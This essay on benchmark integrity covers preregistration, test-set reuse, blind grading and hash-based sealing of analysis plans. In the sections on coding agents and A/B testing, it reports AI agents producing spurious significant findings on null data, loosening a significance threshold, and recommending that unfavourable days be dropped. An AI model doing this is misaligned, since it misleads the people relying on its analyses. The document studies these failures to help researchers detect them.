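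The team also published every run, which matters because a team that reported only its best would have claimed 92%, from the earliest version of the code. Apon and colleagues had declared the third run their last, which would have left 88% as the final figure. They then added a stricter rule for naming differences, which they had developed on the three opened sets, and decided to test it on a new set. Their score on the headline measure fell by 8 points.

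The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the new rule did harm. On the fourth set, the tool without the rule recovered 68 pairs instead of 73 and gave four wrong names instead of one. That set may have been harder. It contained 18 families of programs, compared with 12 in the third, and the tool did worse on pairs that combined several faults (19 of 29) than on pairs with a single fault (54 of 62). Apon and colleagues compared the two versions only after opening the set, so they don't count the comparison as independent evidence. A team could count such a comparison if it froze both versions before opening the set.

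The scoring rules changed twice between runs, each time before the next test set existed. One change stopped counting "no difference" as an error when the test had allowed only movements that couldn't reveal the difference. The tool got all 33 such pairs right in the third run but would have got 26 under the older rule, so the four runs are not strictly comparable on every measure. In the last run, the team let one debatable miss stand, where the tool had answered "axis" and the label was "scale".

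### A second study after a failed pilot

New material can also mean new runs of the same tasks. After the adversarial review undid the central claims of his pilot, Moutesidis collected 20 new runs on the same insecure training application, ten with the complete system and ten without the verifier stage. Before the first run, he specified the run order, the outcome measures, the statistical tests and the exclusion rule. The rule allowed him to drop a run only for an infrastructure failure, and he didn't drop any.

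Many of his choices address specific complaints about the pilot. Each run started from a clean copy of the application with no memory of earlier runs, and the prompts no longer mentioned an experiment. The new grader was a model that followed a scoring guide fixed in advance. It received all the evidence from a run but no information about which version of the system had produced it. One of the two main outcomes needed no grader, because it was the number of findings that the system itself marked as false before sending its report.

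The median number of findings marked false was 2 per run with the verifier stage and 0 without it (*p* = 0.00003). With ten runs per version, two identical systems would separate perfectly only about once in 92,000 times, compared with one in ten in the pilot. The new separation was perfect except for two runs in which another part of the system marked a finding false. But the verifier stage exists to mark findings false, so removing it would be expected to make a difference. The result mostly confirms that the off switch worked, which was worth checking because the pilot's memory switch had not.

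The result for precision, the share of reported findings that the grader judged real, is more informative. Median precision was 0.471 with the verifier stage and 0.353 without it (*p* = 0.0087). Precision was also higher with the stage in the pilot, but this time the ranges overlapped. The worst run with the stage scored 0.294, and the best run without it scored 0.476. The grader was again from the same model family as the system, and the human check of these figures is still pending.

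Moutesidis found no significant difference between the two versions in the share of known security holes they reported (0.25 and 0.20, *p* = 0.158). These shares are based on a frozen list that counted one hole twice. He had set no margin for calling the versions equal, so he doesn't claim that they are.

He logged six deviations. Before the fourth run, he found that the routine that removes login secrets from stored evidence missed one way of encoding them, so some of the lab's secrets were left in the raw records. He didn't repair the defect until the study closed, because the plan did not allow the software version to change and the defect affected both versions of the system alike. He then repaired it and cleaned the records before sharing any evidence.

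After run 11, he added a sentence to both prompts forbidding injection attacks that could alter more than one record, because safety incidents had been reported in two runs, one of each version. The prompts therefore differ between the earlier and later runs, but not between the two versions at any one time. Such a change can shift both medians but is unlikely to create a difference between them.

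Both studies used the same application, so the new runs can't show whether the verifier stage works elsewhere. Moutesidis then preregistered a third study, with 40 more runs on two insecure lab targets, which tested the model verifier separately from the fixed rules around it. The verifier accounted for the suppressed findings (adjusted *p* = 0.004), while the rules alone suppressed no false ones. The complete system kept 93.8% of the findings that the model grader labeled real, but it failed his criterion because the lower confidence bound was 87.5% and had to reach 90%.

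### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can try out the analysis on it first. Researchers develop their prompts and settings on current models, then register the whole procedure and list the kinds of future model that would qualify. They run the registered analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

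To test the idea, they played a dishonest researcher on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to identify AI-written peer reviews. All the reviews dated from 2020, so presumably none were AI-written. In the other, the model compared people's food records for two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. An attempt counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

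They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models from four companies. On 25 March 2026 they registered the protocol, and they later applied it to six new models. For each hack that worked on one model, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released:

mitigation rate = (hacks that failed on the next model) / (hacks that had a next model to be tried on).

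Across all 20 models, the rate was 73.9% for the reviews and 72.7% for the food records. It stayed at least 60% when the dishonest researcher chose strategically which configuration to register, and at least 50% when all the models came from one company.

The 72.7% failure rate for the food records is weak evidence about whether deliberate prompt tricks carry over to a new model. There were 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would reach 53% about three times in ten. If every hack on this task had been luck of that kind, roughly 69% would have failed on the next model, which is close to the observed rate. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and they also try other thresholds. Testing on a new model is still useful because it also guards against lucky results.

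The registered part of the experiment had a single confirmatory model, Grok 4.20, the first to qualify. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Even if the seven results were independent, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, and they probably are not independent, because they all involve the same two models. Thomas and colleagues treat the other five new models as exploratory follow-ups.

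The protocol also needs precise rules about which models qualify, or researchers could wait for a release that suits them. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on price, minimum ability and the share of unusable answers. If a model gives too many unusable answers, the study moves on to the next one that qualifies. An outsider who reads the registration should be able to tell whether a release qualifies.

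The 200-task team could borrow this idea by freezing its repaired scorer and applying it to the next model that qualifies. This would take little work, since it needs no new tasks, but it would test the scorer on the same 200 questions, so a fault that only shows up on other kinds of question would stay hidden.

### When new material is expensive or unavailable

Writing good tasks takes expert time, and a team that has spent a year on a benchmark may not have time for another. Language-model agents now greatly reduce the time needed. The agents in the sealed runs wrote 906 pairs of programs in total. But they worked from the team's own description of what ActRosetta covers, and nobody outside the team prepared or checked a set. Apon and colleagues acknowledge that this tests the description against itself.

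Test material can be new to the team and still be easier than real-world code. The tool did much worse on code that wasn't written for the test. Apon and colleagues audited 40 public repositories, 28 of them relevant, and a simple comparison of outputs found five real mismatches between training and other code. The part of the tool that names differences had an 80% success rate in the final sealed run, but it abstained on all five.

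Liu and colleagues got better results with material from outside. Their checker caught 10 of 14 (71%) conversion bugs that users reported in the 50 hours after the rules were fixed, close to its 76% on the agents' batches. These bug reports take little effort to collect, and the team doesn't choose what goes into them, although it must decide which ones its checker can reasonably cover. The checker caught a higher share, 37 of 40, on a set designed by people.

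Differences in difficulty are easier to handle if the team plans for them. The 200-task team could have written 300 tasks and sealed 100 chosen at random. Because the choice was random, the sealed tasks would be about as hard as the others. But a score on only 100 tasks can easily be off by 9 points. Once the team has traced the misses in the sealed tasks, those tasks become development material like the rest, so a team that expected several repairs would need several sealed sets. The team could instead write new blind sets as needed, but their difficulty would be unknown, so it should test both the old and repaired versions on the same set.

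Apon and colleagues used something like a reserve when they compared NWM with rival models. On the first 30 clips, before the repair, a rival called EgoWM had a clear lead of 0.021. They then drew 60 clips at random from the 120 not yet used in this comparison, and the lead was only 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. The two comparisons also differed in hardware and number of repetitions, so the clips may not explain all of the change. But anyone who had seen only the first 30 clips would have credited the repair with removing a lead that may have been very small all along.

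Some results can't be tested again, because a competition takes place only once or a company has withdrawn an old model. Apon and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked whether the faulty code had worsened NWM's published scores. The public version of the model is not the one that produced those scores, because its developers retrained it after blurring faces in the data. When run with the faulty code, the public version made errors on the longer predictions that were within 5% of the published ones, while the repaired code gave errors 20% to 25% lower. This is consistent with the faulty code having worsened the published scores but doesn't prove it, and more tests of the public model can't settle the question.

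If the 200-task team's model has been retired, the team can still run its repaired scorer on new answers from another model, have people check the verdicts, and then rescore the 200 old answers with a scorer whose error rate is known. If the scorer misjudges 2% of the new answers, about four of its verdicts on the old answers are probably wrong too, assuming the two models write their answers in similar ways. If the retired model used commas and the new one never does, the new answers won't test the disputed repair.

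## How far knowing the results changes judgments

The argument for leaving a frozen score alone assumes that people who know the results will bias their repairs, even unintentionally. If this bias is small, the 200-task team loses more by keeping a faulty scorer than by fixing it. A direct test would give the same faulty scorer to two groups, only one of which has seen the scores, and compare their repairs. The studies below measure related effects instead, such as how much a score rises when developers keep consulting one test set, or whether graders mark differently when they know whose answer they are reading.

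### What a reused test set gives away

Any score on a test set depends partly on luck with the particular items. A developer who sees the score, changes the model and tries again tends to keep changes that happened to suit those items. A team that tries out repairs to a scorer runs much the same risk, except that it changes the scorer and keeps the answers fixed.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can get. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout set reserved for checking. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined them by vote into a classifier, and measured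 its accuracy on the holdout set. With 500 attributes, the measured accuracy was above 63%.

We can reproduce this figure by hand. By chance, about 5% of the useless attributes, or roughly 500, correlate with the label by more than one standard error in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets. On the holdout set, each shifts towards the right label by about 0.015 standard deviations. Their sum shifts by about 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. A shift of a third of a standard deviation is enough to predict 63% of the holdout labels correctly. The analyst used the holdout set only to confirm patterns from the training data, but that was enough to leak information from it.

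As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a program that sits between the analyst and the holdout set. If a pattern looks about equally strong in the training and holdout sets, the program confirms only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. This stopped the overfitting in their experiment. However, each disagreement between the sets reveals a little about the holdout set, so the program can allow only a limited number.

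Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a similar idea to machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They tested it against an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random guesses at 12,000 yes-or-no labels, with 4,000 used for the leaderboard scores. On the ordinary leaderboard, the attacker keeps every set of guesses that gets more than half the leaderboard labels right, then submits their majority vote. With *k* sets of guesses and *n* leaderboard labels, this raises the attacker's score by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*), although the final submission is no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. On the Ladder, each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so the gain grows only like √(log *k*/*n*).

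Ordinary competitors overfitted much less than this attacker. Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-quality contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting, even on the standard leaderboard. The top submissions did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, probably by chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

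### New images, same ranking

These two papers are more than ten years old and predate modern language models. The best-known test of whether reuse does damage in practice is also several years old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had tuned their models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images.

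Each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the leading model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their developers had had more chances to tune them on the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates.

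This is reassuring about developers who tune models, but less so about people who repair benchmarks. Two teams followed nearly the same instructions, but small differences in how they selected images led to test sets with scores more than 10 points apart. Developers couldn't change the selection because the images were fixed, but someone who decides which tasks to drop after seeing the results can.

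Recht and colleagues had to infer the effect of reuse from old models. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured it directly by training 36,000 small models. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best combination twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. The difference in test accuracy between the two picks is how much a developer gains by using the test set to choose settings.

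On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, the average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the type of model. In 48% of runs there was no gain, nearly always because both picks were the same. On MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the average gain was between 0.99 and 1.58 points. Rankings stayed the same on CIFAR-10, while two neighbours swapped places on MRPC. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should admit to it.

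It matters whether every team chooses its settings on the test set. On MRPC, the DeBERTa model led RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both models' settings came from the validation set. RoBERTa scored 87.1% with settings chosen on the test set, so it would have come first if only its developers had chosen them that way. A team that repairs a scorer while looking at its own model's failures is closer to this situation than to one in which every team uses the test set equally.

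The experiment also used a weak form of search, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. The computer drew all 30 combinations at random, without using earlier scores. A person who sees one repair fail to help will usually think about why before trying the next.

### When the feedback is more detailed

Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for many tasks, so a model can be the best in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this weakens the protection that Blum and Hardt described. On a leaderboard with one overall score, most submissions reveal little because they don't set a record. With several tasks, and users who weight them differently, many more submissions are the best at something, and each reveals a bit more about the test set.

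They prove this for the worst case. If the number of tasks is fixed, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions *k* to keep the best scores reliable. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log *k*, the test set has to grow with √*k*. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000.

They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing models, here chosen at random. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The other revealed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

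When the attacker saw only overall records, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. When the attacker saw scores for each task, this average rose to 95.2%. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. No final router came first on the held-out questions.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem, since few developers submit thousands of random routers. But a reviewer who reads stored answers one by one gets much more detailed feedback than the attacker got from either leaderboard. The reassuring ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence about repairs made after reading the answers.

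It also doesn't cover models that have memorized the test, which is a different problem from repeated feedback. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those questions zero credit changed the ranking, but somebody has to choose that exclusion rule too.

### Agents that search for a favourable analysis

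People get tired of trying analyses, and until recently this limited how many they tried. *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) gave four frontier coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of attempts produced a statistically significant result. A single test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time at the usual threshold.

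The paper also proposes a correction that would not work with people because, unlike an agent, they cannot start again without remembering the results. After the agent has finished, the researcher resets it and runs it again on parts of the data to estimate how much more likely it is to choose an analysis when that analysis looks favourable. This tests for the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described.

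Other agents were harder to steer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to pick, from among defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. Across 20 runs per condition, the share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. The confidence intervals overlapped, so neither rise is clear. The instruction did affect one agent's written conclusions. In one run, that agent loosened its significance threshold to accommodate a *p*-value of 0.10.

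The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent allowed to report any compelling finding has far more freedom than one with a fixed hypothesis and an instruction to stay defensible. For the 200-task team, this suggests that a narrow request, such as "make the scorer accept commas", is much safer than an open-ended one, such as "see whether the score is too low".

Real users do make requests of the looser kind. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff analyse A/B tests, in which different customers see different versions of a product. One user said the result would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove it. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended tricks such as dropping unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for attempts like these.

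Auditing the session makes sense because a reviewer who sees one reasonable analysis in the final report can't tell how many others the agent tried. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different beliefs searched different sets of analyses of the same question, and many of their reports passed a methodological review.

### Graders who know whose answer it is

Searching among analyses is different from misjudging a single answer. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested whether language models grade an answer differently when they know which model wrote it. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models then graded the answers twice, once without the name of the model that wrote them and once with it. No model graded its own answers.

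Pardasani and Singh conclude that blind grading is necessary, but their pilot only weakly supports this. They compared 18 pairs of grader and author on the subjective questions and again on the factual ones. Two pairs on the subjective questions and one on the factual questions showed a difference with *p* < 0.05, while chance alone would produce about two such results in 36 comparisons. The smallest *p*-value was 0.0042, and a standard correction for 36 comparisons would require a value below about 0.0014. On the subjective questions, the average difference was positive for ten pairs and negative for eight, so there was no general tendency to reward or punish a known author.

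The paper's most striking number is a 7-point increase in the score that one grader gave one author on questions about the dispute over computer chips (*p* = 0.0249). Pardasani and Singh first analysed such topics separately, then merged them into a broader political category, and they report significant results from both analyses. Testing the data both ways makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. The paper's formula also subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, which would turn every reported increase into a decrease. The wording of the results suggests that the error is in the formula.

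An effect of a few points could still exist, because some pairs shared only 6 to 20 questions. Knowing the author's name also differs from knowing the results, since a grader who knows that GPT-OSS wrote an answer may not know whether passing it would change the ranking.

### A hand correction checked by a blind judge

*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) bears more directly on repairs. Fu trained a small model to solve mathematics problems that include pictures, using eleven different methods, and scored the answers with a program that searched for certain text patterns. An audit of about 340 answers read by hand, plus an automatic recheck of the rest, found that the program had scored some methods up to 30 points too low. One of these methods produced answers in the form "Final answer: A. 5.", and the program marked all 141 of its multiple-choice answers in that format wrong.

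Fu then had a different language model judge the full outputs with the training method hidden. The hand-corrected estimates came within about 1 point of this blind judge's results. Three passes of the judge over the same answers gave 40.5%, 41.1% and 41.0%, so a 1-point difference is not much more than the judge's own variation. But the original program ranked nearly every pair of methods differently from the blind judge.

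This is the best evidence here that people can repair a scorer after seeing its results without biasing the repair much. A strict freeze would have preserved errors of up to 30 points to prevent a bias of about 1 point. But the evidence comes from one project by one author, and the paper reports the 1-point agreement only in summary. The fault was also obvious, since reading "Final answer: A. 5." as A takes no judgment. The blind judge's agreement also doesn't show whether Fu would have looked as hard for the fault if it had favoured the methods expected to win.

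Blind judging did not help with another decision in the same project. Since its first round, Fu had used a set of 319 problems to check whether the trained models could handle problems in general. When Fu compared all eleven methods, their ranking on this set was roughly the reverse of their ranking on an independent benchmark (rank correlation −0.74). Fu withdrew three earlier conclusions that had relied on the set.

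The explanation is plausible. Most of the 319 problems are multiple-choice questions on which every model does little better than guessing, so models that still tend to answer with a single letter may score higher on the set. Fu calls this an interpretation and has not tested it directly. Here, knowing the results was the whole reason for the change, since nobody could have calculated the correlation without them. A team that merely disliked the ranking could have given an equally plausible explanation for some other test set.

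### A drug trial and a galaxy survey

Medical researchers have tried a second, blind review on a much larger scale. The RECORD trial compared the diabetes drug rosiglitazone with older drugs in 4,447 patients. Doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient was getting. A committee that didn't know decided which events counted as heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, but people who did know could influence which cases reached the committee and what was in the files. In 2010 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration went through individual cases and argued that the way they were handled had favoured rosiglitazone.

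The agency required a new adjudication, and a team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reviewed the events without knowing the patients' treatments. The team published its results alongside the original ones in 2013. For cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined, the hazard ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.15) in the original analysis and 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) in the new one, where a value below 1 means fewer events on rosiglitazone. The suspicious cases justified the check, but correcting them barely changed the result.

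By then, everyone in the field knew the trial's result. The new adjudicators were still blind to which drug each patient had taken, so they couldn't tell which way a verdict would shift that result. They could do little about events that nobody had recorded.

The Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, hides the results from its own analysts until the analysis has passed a series of tests. Its third-year analysis still changed after the results were revealed. The collaboration had sorted one of its samples of nearer galaxies, known as lens galaxies, into six groups by distance. The model fitted the two most distant groups poorly, so the collaboration left them out of the main result and said in the paper that it had done so after seeing the results. A poor fit is a reasonable ground for leaving out data, whatever the data imply about the universe. But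 by then the analysts could see how the choice affected their answer, so readers have to judge the reason for themselves.

### How large the effect is, and whether blinding can be restored

How far judgments change seems to depend much more on how many choices people have than on whether they know the results. When graders check an answer against a clear key, knowing the results or the author appears to change the total score very little, by about 1 point in Fu's audit. Choosing the best of 30 random settings gained between 0.1 and 1.6 points in the examples above, not far from the nearly 3 points calculated earlier for the best of eight disputed repairs. With free choice of analysis and detailed feedback, the change has no useful upper limit, since the agents in *Inference After Coding Agents* found significant effects where none existed.

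Strict freezing therefore does more harm than good when a scorer has a plain fault that lowers scores by tens of points, like the decimal-point error in LegalBench's tax task. It is much easier to defend when a repair is disputable and would move the score by two or three points, because the bias from knowing the results could then be as large as the correction. The comma repair to the 200 tasks is clear-cut but small. On this evidence, knowing the score is unlikely to distort that repair, and the greater danger is that the team looks for faults only among the tasks marked as failed.

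The team could restore blinding for individual verdicts by giving all 200 answers, in random order, to two people who haven't seen the scores. These graders would also get the questions and the answer key, but not the model's name or the old verdicts. They should get all the answers or a random sample, because otherwise somebody who knows the score decides which cases they see, which was the weakness in RECORD. The style of an answer may still reveal which model wrote it, as Pardasani and Singh warn, but this matters less if the graders have no stake in the model.

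Blinding is harder to restore for the choice of a rule. The team could describe a type of disputed answer, such as a correct number with the wrong unit, and ask outsiders to choose the rule before telling them how many answers it affects. For a famous benchmark, qualified people who don't know the ranking may be hard to find. A language model in a fresh session has no access to the team's unpublished scores, but the person who writes its prompt usually knows them.

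Once a team has seen its score, it can't decide blind whether to check the scorer. The 200-task team, for example, may have reopened its scorer only because 70% was disappointing. Requiring the same check after every run, whatever the score, would solve this for future runs, as would preregistering the analysis before the model exists.

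## What hashes, seals and timestamps prove

Preregistering an analysis only helps if readers believe the team wrote it when it says it did. If the 200-task team reports that it froze its scorer on Monday and ran the model on Tuesday, readers have to trust the team about the order. Many of the projects described so far publish hashes to back up such claims. A hash can show whether a document has changed, but it doesn't prove several other things that readers tend to assume when they see one.

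### What a hash does

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a digest. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the digest is a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and even a small change gives a completely different one. For example, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

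Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a team that has published a digest can't later swap in a different document that matches it. The only way to recover a file from its digest is to guess files and hash each guess, so a team can publish the digest of a plan without revealing the plan.

A hash function computes the digest from the file's exact contents, regardless of their meaning. Correcting a typo in a plan changes the digest as thoroughly as rewriting an exclusion rule. A mismatched digest shows that something changed, but to find out whether the change mattered, the reader has to compare the two versions, which requires that somebody kept both.

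### Commit and reveal

Suppose the 200-task team wants to prove that it fixed its scorer in advance but doesn't want to publish it yet, because developers could tune their models to it. The team can commit to the scorer now and reveal it later:

1. It puts the scorer, the answer key and the exclusion rules into one document, *d*.
2. It generates a long random value, *r*, and keeps both *d* and *r* secret.
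3. It computes the digest *c* = *H*(*r*, *d*), where *H* is the hash function, and publishes *c* somewhere that records the date.
4. It runs the model and scores the answers.
5. It publishes *d* and *r*. Anyone can now compute *H*(*r*, *d*) and check that the result is *c*.

The random value stops outsiders from working out the document by guessing. If the team committed only to a predicted score out of 200, there would be 201 possible documents, and a laptop could hash them all and find the match in well under a second. A long document can have the same weakness if outsiders know all of it except one threshold. With a 128-bit random value, a guesser would also have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each possible document, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses per second.

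Some uses of hashing cannot use the secret value. Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to share benchmarks on sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism, where publishing the correct answers would spread the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to detect. The questions are published in plain text and the answers only as hashes. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answer and comparing the result with the published hash.

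But anyone who can test a model's answer in this way can also test a guess. A question with four options takes at most four guesses, and a question whose answer is a year between 1900 and 2026 takes at most 127. Hashing each answer together with a public value, such as the text of the question, stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashed answers and using it on every question. A deliberately slow hash function makes each guess take more computation. Neither helps much when there are only a few plausible answers, so the method suits questions whose answers are long or unusual.

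A hashed answer key would also make the comma bug worse. The strings "1,242" and "1242.00" have unrelated digests, so the benchmark needs a rule for writing every answer in one standard form before hashing. If that rule is faulty, outsiders see only that two digests differ and can't tell a formatting problem from a wrong answer. They also can't check the key for errors. Epoch AI, for example, could not have revised FrontierMath from digests alone.

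### Freezing every file that affects a verdict

A team that seals only its written plan can still change its software, and many of the faults described so far were in software. Shen and Zhong (2026) give a good example of a more complete freeze in *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries*. They test decoders, which are programs that take a quantum computer's error signals and propose a correction. The field is far from language models, but the study has familiar parts, including test cases, code that produces verdicts, and rules about which cases count.

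Their freeze is a manifest, a list of every file that contributes to a verdict. It records each file's location, role, size and SHA-256 digest. It also records the operating system, the versions of the programming language and every library, and the commit, which is a saved state of the project in the version-control program git. Another entry records whether any files had uncommitted changes, because the code that ran could then differ from the commit. One combined digest covers the whole set.

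When Shen and Zhong change the pipeline, they make a new freeze that identifies the one it replaces. A reader can follow this chain back to the first version and see what changed at each step. Each study's output file also records the versions of the protocol and code that produced it. Shen and Zhong committed each confirmatory protocol on its own, before they wrote the code that implements it. They committed one protocol together with its data, and they label that study exploratory.

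They also use a script to compare the numbers in their tables with the data files. Hashes would miss a mismatch, since every file can be intact while the paper reports a figure that isn't in any of them.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tests whether language models can work out the physics of unfamiliar worlds, such as one in which force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Before collecting data on a world, Zhang puts the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts into one file and writes the file's digest in its header. The digest can't cover the line it is written on, because adding that line changes the file. Whenever someone commits a change to the project, a program recomputes the digest and blocks the commit if it doesn't match the header.

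This protects well against accidents and quiet edits. It protects less well against someone who edits the criteria and then updates the header to match, because the program compares the file only with its own header. Zhang relies on the git history to expose such an edit, but a project's owner can rewrite that history, so the edit is certain to show only if somebody else has a copy of the original history.

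If Zhang finds a real flaw after running experiments, the old file stays unchanged as the reference for those experiments. The repaired version gets its own digest, and any results published under it must mention the deviation. The 200-task team would therefore keep its original scorer, which can't read commas, along with the repaired one.

In many AI benchmarks, the scorer is a language model that a company runs on its own computers, so the team can't hash it and can record only the name and version that the company reports. Zhang's software checks the reported name after every call to a tested model and stops if it has changed, but it can't detect a replacement that keeps the same name.

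### The date of a seal

A digest contains no date. Git dates each commit using the clock on the author's computer, and the author can set the date to anything. Each commit contains the digest of the one before, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing all the later ones. But someone who holds the only copy can rebuild the whole chain in a few minutes, with any dates they like.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) study what a language model needs to see in order to judge another model's work. They wrote 37 predictions with 83 separately testable clauses, and they report committing each prediction to a repository, a project folder that git tracks, before launching the runs that would test it. The repository was private, and they had not sent the commits to any outside server when they prepared the paper, so no third party had recorded the time. They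 therefore call the predictions "internal pre-commitments" that readers can't verify independently, rather than a preregistration.

The paper lists the digests of all 17 rounds of predictions, so readers will be able to check the predictions if the repository becomes public. A match will show that the predictions haven't changed since the paper appeared in October 2026, but not that they were written before the results. Kumar and colleagues ran the experiments on reference summaries, described below, in August, and a published digest proves only that a document existed by the date the digest was published.

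Establishing the order of events can also require times recorded to the minute. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge of news summaries, when given the source article, does worse if it also sees a correct reference summary. They committed this prediction at 10:38 on 29 August, and the run that tested it finished at 10:52. A registry that recorded only the day couldn't establish which came first. They had already seen related results when they made this prediction. The same was true of a prediction they made at 01:43 that morning about how a judge would do with the reference summary alone, because they had seen how it did with the article and with neither. They disclose both cases. A timestamp would have confirmed the order but wouldn't have shown what the researchers already knew.

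A timestamp dates only the document. To prove that the rules came first, a team must also show that the results did not yet exist, but anyone with access to a model can run it privately before sealing the rules. Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering for a model that has not been released, which solves this problem for teams outside the company building it because they cannot run it beforehand. Having an outsider write the tasks after the seal has a similar effect.

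### A seal four minutes late

In the code-review preprint *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) audited six of the project's sealed documents and found that five had been sealed before the measurements they governed. The sixth, which held the rules for judging claims from an outside tool, was last sealed 4 minutes and 17 seconds into a scoring run that was nearly finished.

The file of digests next to this document has three lines, so Kwon must have sealed the document three times. Only the last version survives. Kwon may have corrected a typo between versions, or the judging rule may have changed. Readers can't tell from the two old digests, because nobody can turn a digest back into a document. If Kwon had kept the old versions, a reader could easily compare them.

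Kwon originally argued in mitigation that someone who rewrote the surviving document after seeing the results would have had little reason to leave in its failed prediction about the tool's error rate. Kwon withdrew the argument after an adversarial review objected that somebody could have changed the judging rule and left the prediction alone. Kwon now labels the rule's timing unverified and claims neither preregistration nor mitigating circumstances for that part of the study.

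Only 32 of the 81 clauses that Kumar and colleagues tested met the standard they had set. This is some evidence of good faith, because people who invent predictions afterwards would presumably invent better ones. Nothing suggests that Kumar and colleagues altered anything, but a dishonest team could leave dozens of failures in place and adjust the one prediction that its main claim depends on, so a poor record of predictions can't replace an outside timestamp.

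The late seal probably made little practical difference, since the affected comparison was not statistically significant. The lost versions offer a more useful lesson, which is that a team can prevent such losses with almost no effort by never overwriting a sealed file.

### Thirty-two sealed predictions

Outside timestamps don't help if a team can choose which of its seals to open. Suppose a forecaster wants to look good at predicting benchmark results. Five pairs of models are about to be compared, and one model in each pair will win, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of winners. The forecaster writes a document for each set, adds a random value to each document, and publishes all 32 digests under different names.

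After the results, exactly one document is right about all five pairs, and the forecaster reveals only that one. Every check succeeds, because the document matches its digest and an outside party recorded the digest before the comparisons took place. A reader who believes it was the only prediction will calculate that a guesser had a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting all five right, when in fact the forecaster was certain to have a perfect prediction to show.

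The same trick works with scoring rules. Suppose the team with eight disputed repairs sealed all eight repaired scorers before the run and later revealed only the one that gave the highest score. It would gain the same 2.8 points by luck, and could truthfully say it had sealed that scorer in advance.

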